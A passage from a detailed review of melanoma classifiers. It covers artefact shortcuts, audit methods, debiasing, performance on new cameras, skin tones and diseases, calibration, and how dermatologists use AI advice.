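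Without scale bars, Moleanalyzer Pro had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. Sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7% with every type of bar, but four of the six bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. With the bar that cut it to 0%, the product flagged all 107 nevi and still missed at least one melanoma. Two bars also lowered the AUC significantly, one of them to 0.520, barely better than guessing. The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity, so a company that tested its product with only one brand of camera could overlook the problem.

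The two experiments are not fully independent. They have the same numbers of nevi and melanomas and the same trial registration number, so they probably used the same lesions. With only 23 melanomas, they provide little evidence on whether ink or bars cause a classifier to miss cancers. The evidence on false alarms is much stronger, and the group that produced it has ties to the product and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate the product's faults.

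### Heat maps and cropped images

Winkler's group knew which feature to test, but when researchers don't know what a classifier has learned, they often begin with a heat map, also called a saliency map. In the simplest kind, a program calculates how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the classifier's score, then colours the picture so that the most influential areas stand out. The heat maps for the inked moles highlighted the blue marks, consistent with the comparison of marked and unmarked pictures.

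A heat map on its own is weaker evidence because it shows which area the score is sensitive to, but not which property of that area matters. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues point out in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that heat maps work best for features with a definite location. A lesion's colour, pigment pattern and outline all lie in the same place on the map, and a change in lighting affects the whole picture.

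Heat maps can also misrepresent how the network works. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite research in which some heat maps stayed the same after researchers replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones. They also cite an experiment in which common explanation methods did not reliably reveal a false signal that researchers had planted in the training images.

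Yesil Science's *AI model detects melanoma with high accuracy* (2026) reports that a new classifier relies on the borders of the image. The claim goes back to a September 2026 preprint by Baran and Karakoyun, who combined two networks and tested them by cross-validation on 1,199 images from the ISIC Archive, each of a different patient. The combined classifier correctly identified 545 of 621 melanomas and 526 of 578 benign lesions. The evidence about borders is a pair of hand-picked heat maps, for two of the 52 false alarms, in which the networks responded to artefacts near the edge of the picture. These maps show that this may happen occasionally, but not that the classifier generally relies on borders or that the artefacts caused those two errors.

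A simple way to test whether a classifier relies on an image's borders would be to crop them or cover them with a plain mask and see whether the scores change. This can show that the hidden part affected the score, but not which feature of it was responsible. Both methods also introduce other changes, since cropping makes the lesion appear larger and a black mask may be unlike anything in the training images. Nor can they separate a shortcut from a real sign that overlaps it, as when ink is drawn across the edge of the mole.

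### Generated counterfactual images

DeGrave's team wanted a method that could find features nobody had thought to test. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, the final version of their audit, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2023. For each classifier, they trained an image generator to alter a photograph until the classifier's score crossed the decision threshold, while keeping the picture realistic and close to the original. The resulting counterfactual image shows how the photograph would have had to differ to get the opposite classification. The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph, and the team compared the two in case the generator had altered both in some irrelevant way.

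The audit covered five classifiers: DeepDerm, a reproduction of the Esteva classifier trained on the original data; the phone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection; the academic classifier ModelDerm; and a copy of the approach that won the 2020 ISIC contest. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of image pairs without knowing which version the classifier considered malignant. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma and described any differences in their own words.

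The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. A darker lesion nearly always raised the score, as it would for a doctor. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, to the number of colours or to a blue-white veil. But the skin around the lesion mattered too:

| Feature of the surroundings | Effect on the classifiers' scores |
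|---|---|
| Hair | Usually lower in dermoscopic images, sometimes higher in ordinary photographs |
| Pronounced skin grooves | Lower for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely a factor for the others |
| Brown spots | Higher for some classifiers and lower for others |
| Pinker picture | Higher for some classifiers and lower for others |
| Darker surrounding skin | Higher for all five in ordinary photographs |

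A classifier that relies on hair can miss a cancer as well as raise a false alarm. ModelDerm, which had not trained on dermoscopic images, called a melanoma in one such image benign. It called the image malignant when it was altered to show less hair, a paler lesion and more redness. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Daneshjou, a dermatologist on the team, suggested that a training set might happen to include many melanomas on hairy skin, which would lead a classifier to associate hair with cancer. In dermoscopic images, the audit more often found that hair was associated with benign lesions, and a similar coincidence in the training data could explain that.

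A generator can change several features of an image at once, so a counterfactual image does not prove which change altered the score. DeGrave and colleagues tested colour separately. Without using the generator, they shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images by fixed amounts and recorded the five classifiers' scores. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma scores by as much as 0.17 and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactual images had indicated. Different lighting or camera settings could therefore change a diagnosis.

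They could not repeat this check for most other features, because no reliable tool could add a pigment network, for instance, without altering anything else. Even for darker skin, they could not tell whether a classifier was responding to skin tone or to poor lighting. The audit also depends on what two dermatologists could notice and describe, so it could miss a pattern that only a classifier detects. The number of pairs in which a feature changed is only a rough guide to its importance, since it also depends on how common the feature is and how easily the generator can draw it.

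### Testing the audits themselves

An audit is useful only if it correctly identifies what a classifier relies on, which is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for most classifiers. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested an audit on classifiers for which they did know the answer. They built an image generator with seven settings, one for each sign on the seven-point checklist. To audit a classifier, they raised one setting from 0 to 1, left the others alone and measured how the classifier's score changed.

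They then trained classifiers, called positive controls, to each detect a single sign, such as blood vessels, instead of melanoma. A sound audit should show that each control responds most strongly to its own sign. The first attempt did not meet the criterion the team had set in advance. The control for the blue-white veil responded mainly to blood vessels and pigmentation, and only weakly to the veil.

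The problem was largely with the control. Very few of its training images had a clear veil, and the images labelled high in veil differed from those labelled low much more in blood vessels than in veil, so the control had itself learned a shortcut. The team therefore built new controls from pairs of images that differed strongly in one sign and hardly at all in the other six. The audit identified the right sign for all 16 of these controls, which covered four signs. It also did so for all 12 controls built with labels from a second model. These covered only three of the four signs because the fourth had too few matched pairs.

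The team also tested TCAV, a widely used alternative that examines the network's internal features instead of altering the picture. It looks for a direction in those features that separates images with a given sign from other images, then measures whether moving in that direction would raise the score. It identified the right sign for 11 of the 16 controls.

The team also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so the classifiers had nothing real to learn about melanoma. The audit still found statistically significant positive effects in 13% of its tests on them. A rule based only on which sign had the largest effect would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation detectors. A significant result therefore proves little until researchers compare its size with those in classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

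Pigmentation passed that comparison. Turning up Rahman's pigmentation setting raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 images and all six trained on HAM10000, by about four times the average effect in the shuffled classifiers. That agrees with DeGrave's finding that dark pigment matters most. However, the setting also changed other signs, and it increased the blue-white veil even more than the pigmentation. Further calculations suggested that the veil was not the main cause of the higher scores, but they could not rule out unmeasured changes.

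These results support counterfactual audits in general more than they support any particular finding about ink or hair. All seven settings control features of the lesion that dermatologists use, and none adds a ruler or a pen mark. The images were only 128 pixels wide, and no dermatologist judged them. The team also chose the matched design after the first one failed, although they set the new rule before running the new tests. An audit like DeGrave's is a good way to find suspected shortcuts, but each one still needs a direct test.

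### Removing shortcuts

The simplest remedy is to keep ink and scale bars out of the images, as Winkler's group recommended after both experiments. A clinic can photograph a lesion before marking it and switch off the camera's scale. But every user has to be told to do this, and it doesn't fix the images already in the archives that developers use to train their networks.

Cropping had the best result in the ink experiment, with only three false alarms and no missed melanomas. But the images were cropped by hand, and cropping can't remove ink that touches the lesion. It also removes useful evidence. Brown spots on nearby skin can indicate a patient's age or years in the sun, a risk factor for melanoma, and skin grooves can show which part of the body the lesion is on. In Tschandl's 2020 study, medical students diagnosed one kind of precancerous patch better after learning to look for sun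 damage around it.

One way to tell useful background from a shortcut is to ask whether its association with cancer would hold in another clinic. Sun damages skin in much the same way everywhere, while the use of ink depends on local habit. Hair and skin grooves are harder to classify. They give some information about the site of a lesion, but a network may have learned their link with cancer from the particular mix of patients in the archive.

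Developers can also edit the artefacts out of the images with software or correct for them during training. Rahman's team cite a study of seven kinds of visual artefact that found current methods of this sort do not remove the bias from skin-lesion classifiers. Painting over a ruler can leave a smooth patch, which a network can learn to rely on as easily as the ruler.

Balancing the training data addresses the cause. In the invented example, if doctors had inked 30% of the nevi as well as 30% of the melanomas, ink would not have helped the network predict the diagnosis. But developers can only balance features they know about and have recorded for each image, and balancing sharply reduces the number of images available for training. Rahman's matching on the second model's labels left between 109 and 190 training pairs for each of three signs and only 37 for the fourth. The pairs still differed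 noticeably in other signs when the team checked them with the other set of labels.

Causal training is meant to avoid the need for such records. In *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a network with two branches, one meant for signs of disease and the other for irrelevant features such as artefacts. Training penalises overlap between the information in the two branches. The network then combines a picture's disease features with each of 50 typical patterns from the other branch and averages the results, so that no particular set of irrelevant features should sway the diagnosis.

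They compared this network, CausalProto, with an ordinary CNN and with other methods designed to resist shortcuts. One of these, Group DRO, gives extra weight during training to the groups of images on which the network does worst. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the share of each disease's images that the network classifies correctly, averaged across the diseases.

| | HAM10000 | ISIC 2019 | PAD-UFES-20 (phone photographs) |
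|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN (ResNet-50) | 73.5% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 76.0% | 71.2% | 63.0% |
| CausalVAE, an earlier causal method | 76.4% | 71.2% | 63.0% |
| CausalProto | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

The gains are large, with the averaging step accounting for about four points on each dataset, but they are not good evidence that CausalProto ignores shortcuts. The training and test images in each comparison came from the same collection, where a shortcut helps a classifier, so a network that stopped using one might well score lower. The method also does not guarantee that ink ends up in the branch for irrelevant features, because a program that has only images and diagnoses cannot easily distinguish a mark that usually accompanies melanoma from a sign of melanoma.

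Jia and colleagues support their claim with heat maps that highlight the lesion, but these have the weaknesses already described. A stronger test would repeat Winkler's experiments on CausalProto, using the same moles with and without ink or a scale bar, and count how many diagnoses change.

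## New cameras, skin tones and diseases: performance outside the training data

Even a classifier that relies on no shortcuts can lose accuracy in a new clinic, because cameras, patients and diseases differ between clinics. Researchers call images unlike those in the training set "out-of-distribution". An ordinary classifier does not flag them.

### Why every picture gets a diagnosis

A typical CNN's final layer calculates its probabilities from a raw score for each diagnosis, using a formula called softmax:

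probability of a diagnosis = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the diagnoses

Suppose a network is trained to recognize only melanoma, nevus and basal cell carcinoma, and someone submits a photograph of eczema, an itchy inflammation of the skin. The network's raw scores are 4 for basal cell carcinoma, 1 for melanoma and 0.5 for nevus. The formula converts these to 92.6%, 4.6% and 2.8%. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so none is left for any other diagnosis.

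The formula also discards any sign that the picture fits none of the diagnoses well, because it uses only the differences between the raw scores. If all three scores were seven points lower, at −3, −6 and −6.5, the probabilities would be exactly the same. The 92.6% therefore means that basal cell carcinoma fits much better than the other two diagnoses, but it may still fit badly.

A picture can be unfamiliar to a classifier because of the image (camera, lighting, zoom), the patient (skin tone, age, part of the body) or the disease. These often change together. A clinic in another country may use different cameras, see darker skin and treat more infections than the hospital that supplied the training images, so a fall in accuracy there would not by itself show which difference was responsible.

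### Rotations, zooms and second photographs

Rotating a photograph of a mole can change a CNN's output. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021) trained three common kinds of CNN to tell melanomas from nevi and tested them on two sets with several pictures of each lesion. They made the variants in one set with software, for example by rotating or zooming, while the other set contained separate photographs of the same lesions. Minor changes to the image affected the classifications of all three networks on both sets.

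Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, measured how often a classifier gives inconsistent diagnoses for different pictures of the same lesion. Their CNNs matched dermatologists at telling melanomas from nevi, and the researchers chose a threshold at which their main network had about the same sensitivity as the dermatologists. In a test set from a teledermatology service for US veterans, 24 (30%) of the 79 lesions with more than one picture received inconsistent diagnoses. Rotating or mirroring a picture, or changing its brightness or contrast, produced inconsistent diagnoses for 16 of 101 lesions in the same set.

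Across three test sets, the median change in score after an alteration was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the threshold for the veterans' images was 0.209, so a change that small can cross it, for example by raising a score from 0.200 to 0.214. Any threshold produces some inconsistency of this kind, and a dermatologist might also waver over a borderline mole. The flip rates therefore show that a single picture is an unreliable basis for a decision, but they do not show that the network is less consistent than a doctor.

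Young's team had already trained on rotated and brightened pictures, and Esteva and colleagues on rotated ones. Young's team suggests that this helps only partly because a picture can be altered in endless ways and a network trains on a limited number of them. Maron and colleagues tested three remedies: adding more altered pictures to the training data, averaging the scores of several altered copies of each test picture, and anti-aliasing, which smooths the network's internal grids before it shrinks them. All three reduced brittleness without lowering accuracy, but the improvement on real repeat photographs was minor. A second photograph can change the angle, focus and glare at once, which is harder to imitate with software.

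Developers can now run such tests on public images. Maron, Schlager and colleagues, in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (2021), released images of 319 biopsied lesions, 194 of them melanomas, along with degraded and slightly altered copies. They keep the diagnoses secret and score the results themselves so that developers can't train on the answers. All four CNNs they tested were susceptible to the changes. The ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* contains real repeat photographs from a study of two commercial CNNs, in 117 series of five dermoscopic images taken one after another.

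Moving from one hospital's images to another's can have a larger effect. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, analysed the 2019 ISIC contest, in which 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 images from Vienna and Barcelona. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on the test images from the Vienna collection, HAM10000, and 58.8% on those from Barcelona. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, presents this gap as an effect of dataset shift, the difference between training and test data. But the training data included Barcelona images, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. The Barcelona images were probably also harder to classify, because the organisers had chosen them to reflect the uneven quality of everyday practice.

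The contest produced clearer evidence that networks learn where a picture comes from. On images from one source within the Vienna collection, the top 25 algorithms correctly identified 99.0% of the nevi and none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues think the mix of melanomas and nevi from each source probably explains such differences. If a camera system supplied mostly nevi, networks can then use the look of its images as a shortcut, much as they use ink.

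### Skin tone

The public archives consist mostly of images of light skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built a test set called Diverse Dermatology Images from 656 photographs of lesions biopsied at Stanford between 2010 and 2020. They grouped patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, which runs from I (the lightest, which burns easily) to VI (the darkest). They matched patients of types V and VI with patients of types I and II by age, sex, date and, as far as possible, diagnosis.

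They tested ModelDerm, DeepDerm (the reproduction of Esteva's classifier) and a network with the same architecture as DeepDerm but trained only on HAM10000. Each classifier kept the decision threshold set during its original development. Three dermatologists also judged every photograph, and their majority vote counted as their answer.

| | AUC in original test | AUC, all 656 images | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers flagged, light skin (of 49) | Cancers flagged, dark skin (of 48) |
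|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 20 | 6 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 34 | 11 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1 | 3 |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 41 | 19 |

On dark skin, DeepDerm ranked cancers above harmless lesions no more often than chance. The HAM10000 network had the highest AUC of the three algorithms but flagged only four of the 97 cancers, because its original threshold was far too high for these images. It had been trained only on dermoscopic images, and the test images were ordinary photographs.

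Skin tone alone does not explain the large falls from the original tests, because every lesion in the set had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, and the dermatologists did not do very well on them either. The gap between light and dark skin is more informative, and the dermatologists had one too. They flagged 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin. This is partly because they flagged lesions on dark skin less readily, since they also cleared more of the harmless ones there (79% against 60%). But their lower AUC on dark skin shows that they were also worse at telling cancers from harmless lesions. If developers use such judgements as training labels, the labels will contain more missed cancers for dark-skinned patients.

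The matching also left more uncommon diseases among the cancers on dark skin. The researchers classed 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as uncommon, a group that includes lymphomas of the skin, compared with seven of 49 on light skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues kept only common diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, with an AUC of 0.70 on dark skin and 0.68 on light. DeepDerm still did worse on dark skin (0.55 against 0.64), as did the HAM10000 network (0.62 against 0.75). These figures are rough because only 16 cancers were left on dark skin, but unfamiliar diseases seem to account for some of the apparent effect of skin tone.

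Training DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network further on the new images closed the gap between light and dark skin. The researchers used 60% of the set for training, 20% to choose the best version and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. DeepDerm's AUC became 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, and the HAM10000 network's became 0.74 and 0.77. An AUC of 0.74 is still too low for clinical use. Group DRO and two other methods meant to even out performance between groups did not close the gap when the researchers applied them to DeepDerm's original training images. That is a good argument for collecting more varied images instead of relying on special training methods. However, the retrained networks had also learned from Stanford's own photographs and from the uncommon cancers, so the wider range of skin tones does not explain all of the improvement.

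More recent work finds a smaller gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, pooled several studies and found an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four newer or differently trained networks on the Stanford images. Each network's balanced accuracy was 0.10 to 0.18 lower on its worst skin-tone group than on its best. The worst group was the lightest skin for a network trained on cancer images and the darkest for DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so chance could easily have produced a gap of this size or hidden a consistent one.

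Newer models can still do very badly on dark skin. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tested two text-generating medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, on photographs of ten common skin diseases. Both did worst on Fitzpatrick type VI, the darkest skin type, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%. The developers of a competing model ran the test, which measured how well the models named skin diseases in general, not how well they detected melanoma.

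The Fitzpatrick scale adds uncertainty to all these comparisons. It classifies skin by its reaction to sunlight, which is only loosely related to colour, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites research questioning whether raters assign skin types consistently enough for fairness tests. Most of the cancers in the Stanford set were also not melanomas. The evidence on melanoma in dark skin is therefore thinner than the number of studies suggests, partly because melanoma is much rarer there.

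### Palms, soles, nails and melanomas without pigment

Melanomas on dark skin also tend to occur in different places. Acral melanoma, which grows on the palms, soles and nail beds, makes up a small share of melanomas in white patients and a much larger share in people with dark skin. Its dermoscopic signs differ from those of other melanomas. The skin of the palms and soles has parallel ridges and furrows, and pigment usually follows the furrows in a harmless mole and the ridges in a melanoma. Under a nail, melanoma often starts as a dark band. A network trained on moles on the back has had little chance to learn these signs, as PanDerm's results on palms and soles suggested.

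A classifier's overall sensitivity can hide its failures on a rare type of melanoma. If 3% of the melanomas in a test are acral, a classifier that catches 90% of the others and misses every acral one still has a sensitivity of 87.3%. The ISIC 2019 data give all melanomas a single label, so a developer cannot calculate sensitivity for each type from the labels alone. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* describes a test at eight hospitals that deliberately included rare melanoma types and special body sites for this reason.

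Melanomas with little or no pigment lack the dark color that raised classifiers' scores most in DeGrave's audit. In the ISIC contest, the top 25 algorithms correctly identified 71% of pigmented melanomas and 46% of unpigmented ones. They mistook 27% of the unpigmented melanomas for basal cell carcinoma, which is often pink, as unpigmented melanoma is.

When the labels for melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are counted together, however, the algorithms recognised about 78% of the unpigmented melanomas as cancer and 74% of the pigmented ones. They mistook many of the pigmented melanomas for nevi. A clinic that biopsied every lesion with a cancer label would therefore have missed no larger a share of the unpigmented melanomas than of the pigmented ones. Labelling a melanoma as basal cell carcinoma could still cause delay, since doctors usually treat that cancer as less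 urgent. As in any test on biopsied lesions, the figures leave out the pale melanomas that nobody recognised.

### Diseases missing from the training data

The 2019 contest also tested algorithms on diseases that were absent from the training images. The training images covered eight diagnoses, and the test images included a ninth group of other conditions, which the algorithms were supposed to label as unknown. The teams knew about this group in advance and had good reason to prepare for it, because it counted for as much of the final score as melanoma did.

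Nearly all of them failed. The top 25 algorithms recognised an average of 11% of these images as unknown, about the same as choosing at random among nine labels. They gave 47.1% a cancer diagnosis. The results differed by condition:

| Condition absent from training | Labelled as a cancer | Most common wrong label | Recognised as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 57% | Basal cell carcinoma (44%) | 10% |
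| Normal variants, such as darker patches of skin | 53% | Melanoma (31%) | 12% |
| Inflammation, such as eczema and psoriasis | 48% | Basal cell carcinoma (36%) | 10% |
| Benign growths | 39% | Basal cell carcinoma (28%) | 11% |
| Infections | 30% | Benign keratosis (18%) | 14% |

The networks mostly misclassified the pink conditions as basal cell carcinoma and the dark patches as melanoma, as one would expect of networks that assign each image to the most similar category available. The winning team went further than most by training a model on its own collection of healthy skin, warts and cysts, yet its algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the unknown images. There are many more skin conditions than any team could collect examples of.

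Eighteen dermatologists judged batches of 30 contest images and correctly labelled 26% of the conditions missing from the training data, against 6% for the algorithms. The algorithms did better on most of the eight diagnoses they were trained on. The top three algorithms, for example, correctly identified 91% of the basal cell carcinomas, while the dermatologists identified 70%.

Kunwor and colleagues argue that unfamiliar diseases reduce accuracy more than skin tone does. They froze a CNN trained on HAM10000 and the 2019 contest images, then trained only a simple classifier on its internal features. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the eight familiar diagnoses and 0.21 on seven broad groups of mostly non-cancerous conditions, where guessing would give 0.14. DermLIP, a foundation model trained on dermatology images and text, fell less, from 0.52 to 0.36. DINOv3, which had no special training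 on skin, also scored higher than the CNN on the unfamiliar conditions, at 0.31. A network trained to separate melanoma from nevus seems to lose details that it would need to recognise eczema.

The evidence that performance fell is stronger than the evidence that disease affects it more than skin tone does. The cancer images were dermoscopic and the images of unfamiliar conditions were ordinary photographs, so the drop from 0.62 to 0.21 combines a change of disease with a change of camera. The skin-tone gap comes from a different task, with two possible answers instead of seven. Still, Kunwor and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rikhye and colleagues, who likewise found that a commercial teledermatology system's errors were more closely related to the type of condition than to patients' demographics.

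With only ten labelled examples of each group of conditions, DermLIP reached 0.41, slightly higher than its score with the full training set, while the cancer-trained CNN stayed at 0.19. A clinic with an unusual mix of diseases might therefore gain more from starting with a broadly trained model than from collecting thousands of local images, although 0.41 is still far too low for diagnosis.

### Calibration and abstention

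Even if a classifier cannot avoid errors on unfamiliar images, its confidence scores could show when it is likely to be wrong. This requires calibration, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, nine in ten of the diagnoses it makes with 90% confidence should be correct.

Most CNNs are overconfident. Developers often correct this by dividing every raw score by the same number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. Dividing the scores in the eczema example by 2 lowers the probability of basal cell carcinoma from 92.6% to 71.6% without changing the ranking of the diagnoses.

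The correction is reliable only for images like those the developer used to choose the number. Young and colleagues calibrated their networks and then tested them on other collections, where every network was less well calibrated. According to its calibration, their main network should have been right on 90.7% of the veterans' teledermatology images, but it was right on 77.2%. The network could also be wrong when it was highly confident. Its eighth most confident diagnosis among Brinker's 100 dermoscopic images was incorrect.

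A classifier can also abstain, declining to diagnose doubtful images and referring them to a doctor. One popular way to choose those images is Monte Carlo dropout, which *MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) applied to a CNN trained on the 2019 contest images. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's internal values at each training step (30% in *MelanomaNet*) so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network several times (ten in *MelanomaNet*), getting slightly different probabilities each time.

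The program averages the ten sets of probabilities and calculates the entropy of the average:

uncertainty = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the average probabilities of the diagnoses. The result is 0 when one diagnosis has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. MelanomaNet flags any picture with an uncertainty above 0.5 for review by a doctor. The following pictures are invented, and the network chooses only between melanoma and nevus:

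| Melanoma probability in the ten runs | Average | Uncertainty of the average | Average uncertainty of the single runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 every time | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 | No |
| 0.70 every time | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 0.98 in five runs, 0.42 in five | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 | Yes |

The runs average 0.70 on both of the last two pictures. When every run gives 0.70, the picture itself is ambiguous, and more training data would not help much. Disagreement between runs probably means that the network has trained on too few similar lesions.

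The method can miss errors because all ten runs can agree on a wrong answer. MelanomaNet applies dropout only immediately before its final layer, so every run starts from the same description of the picture. If that description makes eczema look like basal cell carcinoma, all ten runs may give that diagnosis with high confidence, and the program will not flag the picture. Ilyosbekov did not test this, because the contest's training images include no unknown conditions, and did not report whether flagged diagnoses were wrong more often than unflagged ones. One of the two published examples is a melanoma that the program flagged even though the network identified it correctly with 100% confidence.

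Young and colleagues did test abstention on skin images, using a different method called the gambler's loss. It gives the network an extra output for "no answer" and trains it to use that output on pictures it would probably get wrong. These networks were no better at identifying their own errors than ordinary networks that gave no answer on the pictures where their confidence was lowest.

The networks, trained only on melanomas and nevi, also failed to flag new diseases. They rejected seborrheic keratoses and actinic keratoses no more often than they rejected melanomas. A rule strict enough to reject most of the unfamiliar lesions would therefore reject most melanomas too, leaving the classifier to diagnose mainly the easy nevi.

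Poor images are easier to catch than unfamiliar diseases, because a program can measure sharpness without any information about disease. Cino and colleagues used three standard measures of blur to search for unusable pictures in the contest data, and a camera could run similar checks and prompt the user to take another photograph while the patient is still in the room. A person still has to notice unfamiliar diseases. In a dermatology clinic, a doctor who recognises eczema has no reason to submit it to a melanoma classifier, but patients who photograph their own skin at home do not have that protection.

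## What happens when doctors use the classifier's advice

Reader studies compare doctors with classifiers, but in a clinic the doctor would usually see the classifier's output before deciding. The doctor might catch the classifier's mistakes, or abandon a correct diagnosis because the classifier gave a different one. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports both effects in a series of experiments.

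### Four kinds of advice

The classifier was ResNet34, a CNN with 34 layers, trained on the HAM10000 images to choose among seven diagnoses. Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (grouped with very early squamous cell carcinoma) counted as malignant, and the other four as benign. The CNN correctly diagnosed 80.3% of the test images from the 2018 ISIC contest, better than most human readers of the same images.

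The team then recruited 302 raters from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. The raters worked online through batches of 28 dermoscopic images, four for each diagnosis. They diagnosed each image unaided, then saw one of four kinds of support and could change their answer.

| Support | Average time per answer | Effect on correct diagnoses |
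|---|---|---|
| CNN's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| CNN's probability that the lesion was malignant | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the CNN | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
| Share of 511 earlier human readers who chose each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

The raters had to name a disease, and a malignancy score of 84% does not help them choose between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The similar images contained more information, but the raters had to interpret the resemblance themselves, and they opened fewer of these images as the test went on.

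A single score can help dermatologists when the diagnosis has only two possible answers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), Maron, Utikal and colleagues gave 12 dermatologists a CNN's classification of each lesion as a melanoma or a nevus. The dermatologists' sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6% and their accuracy from 65.0% to 73.6%, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve the Diversity of Dermatological Skin Color Pathology*.

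Tschandl's raters were also cautious with the malignancy score, without being told to be. On average, they switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis at a score below 25%, rather than at 50%. On the CNN's ROC curve, their cutoff gave higher sensitivity and a better overall balance between missed malignancies and false alarms than 50% would have.

Another way to improve the advice is to change the classifier's training goal. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) built human preferences into the training in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* that dermatologists who used the resulting model diagnosed more accurately and made better treatment decisions than with a conventionally trained model or no AI.

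Combining doctors' diagnoses with a classifier's output helps because the two make partly different mistakes. On 600 of the images, single raters were right 64.8% of the time, votes by groups of three to five raters were right 73.7% of the time, and the CNN was right 76.9% of the time. Averaging the groups' votes with the CNN's probabilities raised accuracy to 81.0%.

### Who gains most

The least experienced raters gained most from the CNN's probabilities. They changed their first diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the experts. But the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18), so experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in gain between raters.

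The benefit of the classifier's advice also depended on the rater's confidence. Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the rater gave it faster than their own average. Experts gained 13.4% on images where they had hesitated and nothing on the rest (−0.7%, 95% confidence interval −6.8% to 5.4%). Their quick answers were usually right, so the CNN had little to add. Tschandl's team therefore suggests that experts who feel sure should ignore the classifier. This advice is sensible for this group, but the evidence comes from only 15 experts, and speed is a crude measure of confidence.

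Krakowski and colleagues pooled ten studies, published between 2017 and 2022, that compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI.

| | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 74.8% | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Residents | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Other medical professionals | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

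Sensitivity and specificity both rose in every group, so the clinicians did not simply become more willing to suspect cancer. With AI, the group that includes general practitioners, nurse practitioners and medical students did about as well as dermatologists without it.

These gains are probably overstated. In most of the studies, including Tschandl's, clinicians judged each case first without the classifier and then with it, so some of the improvement could come from looking twice. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) included a control group for this reason. Trainee doctors at two Korean hospitals examined patients with suspicious lesions and recorded a diagnosis. For 144 cases they then consulted ModelDerm, the academic classifier that DeGrave and Daneshjou also tested, and for 141 they only reviewed their own photographs.

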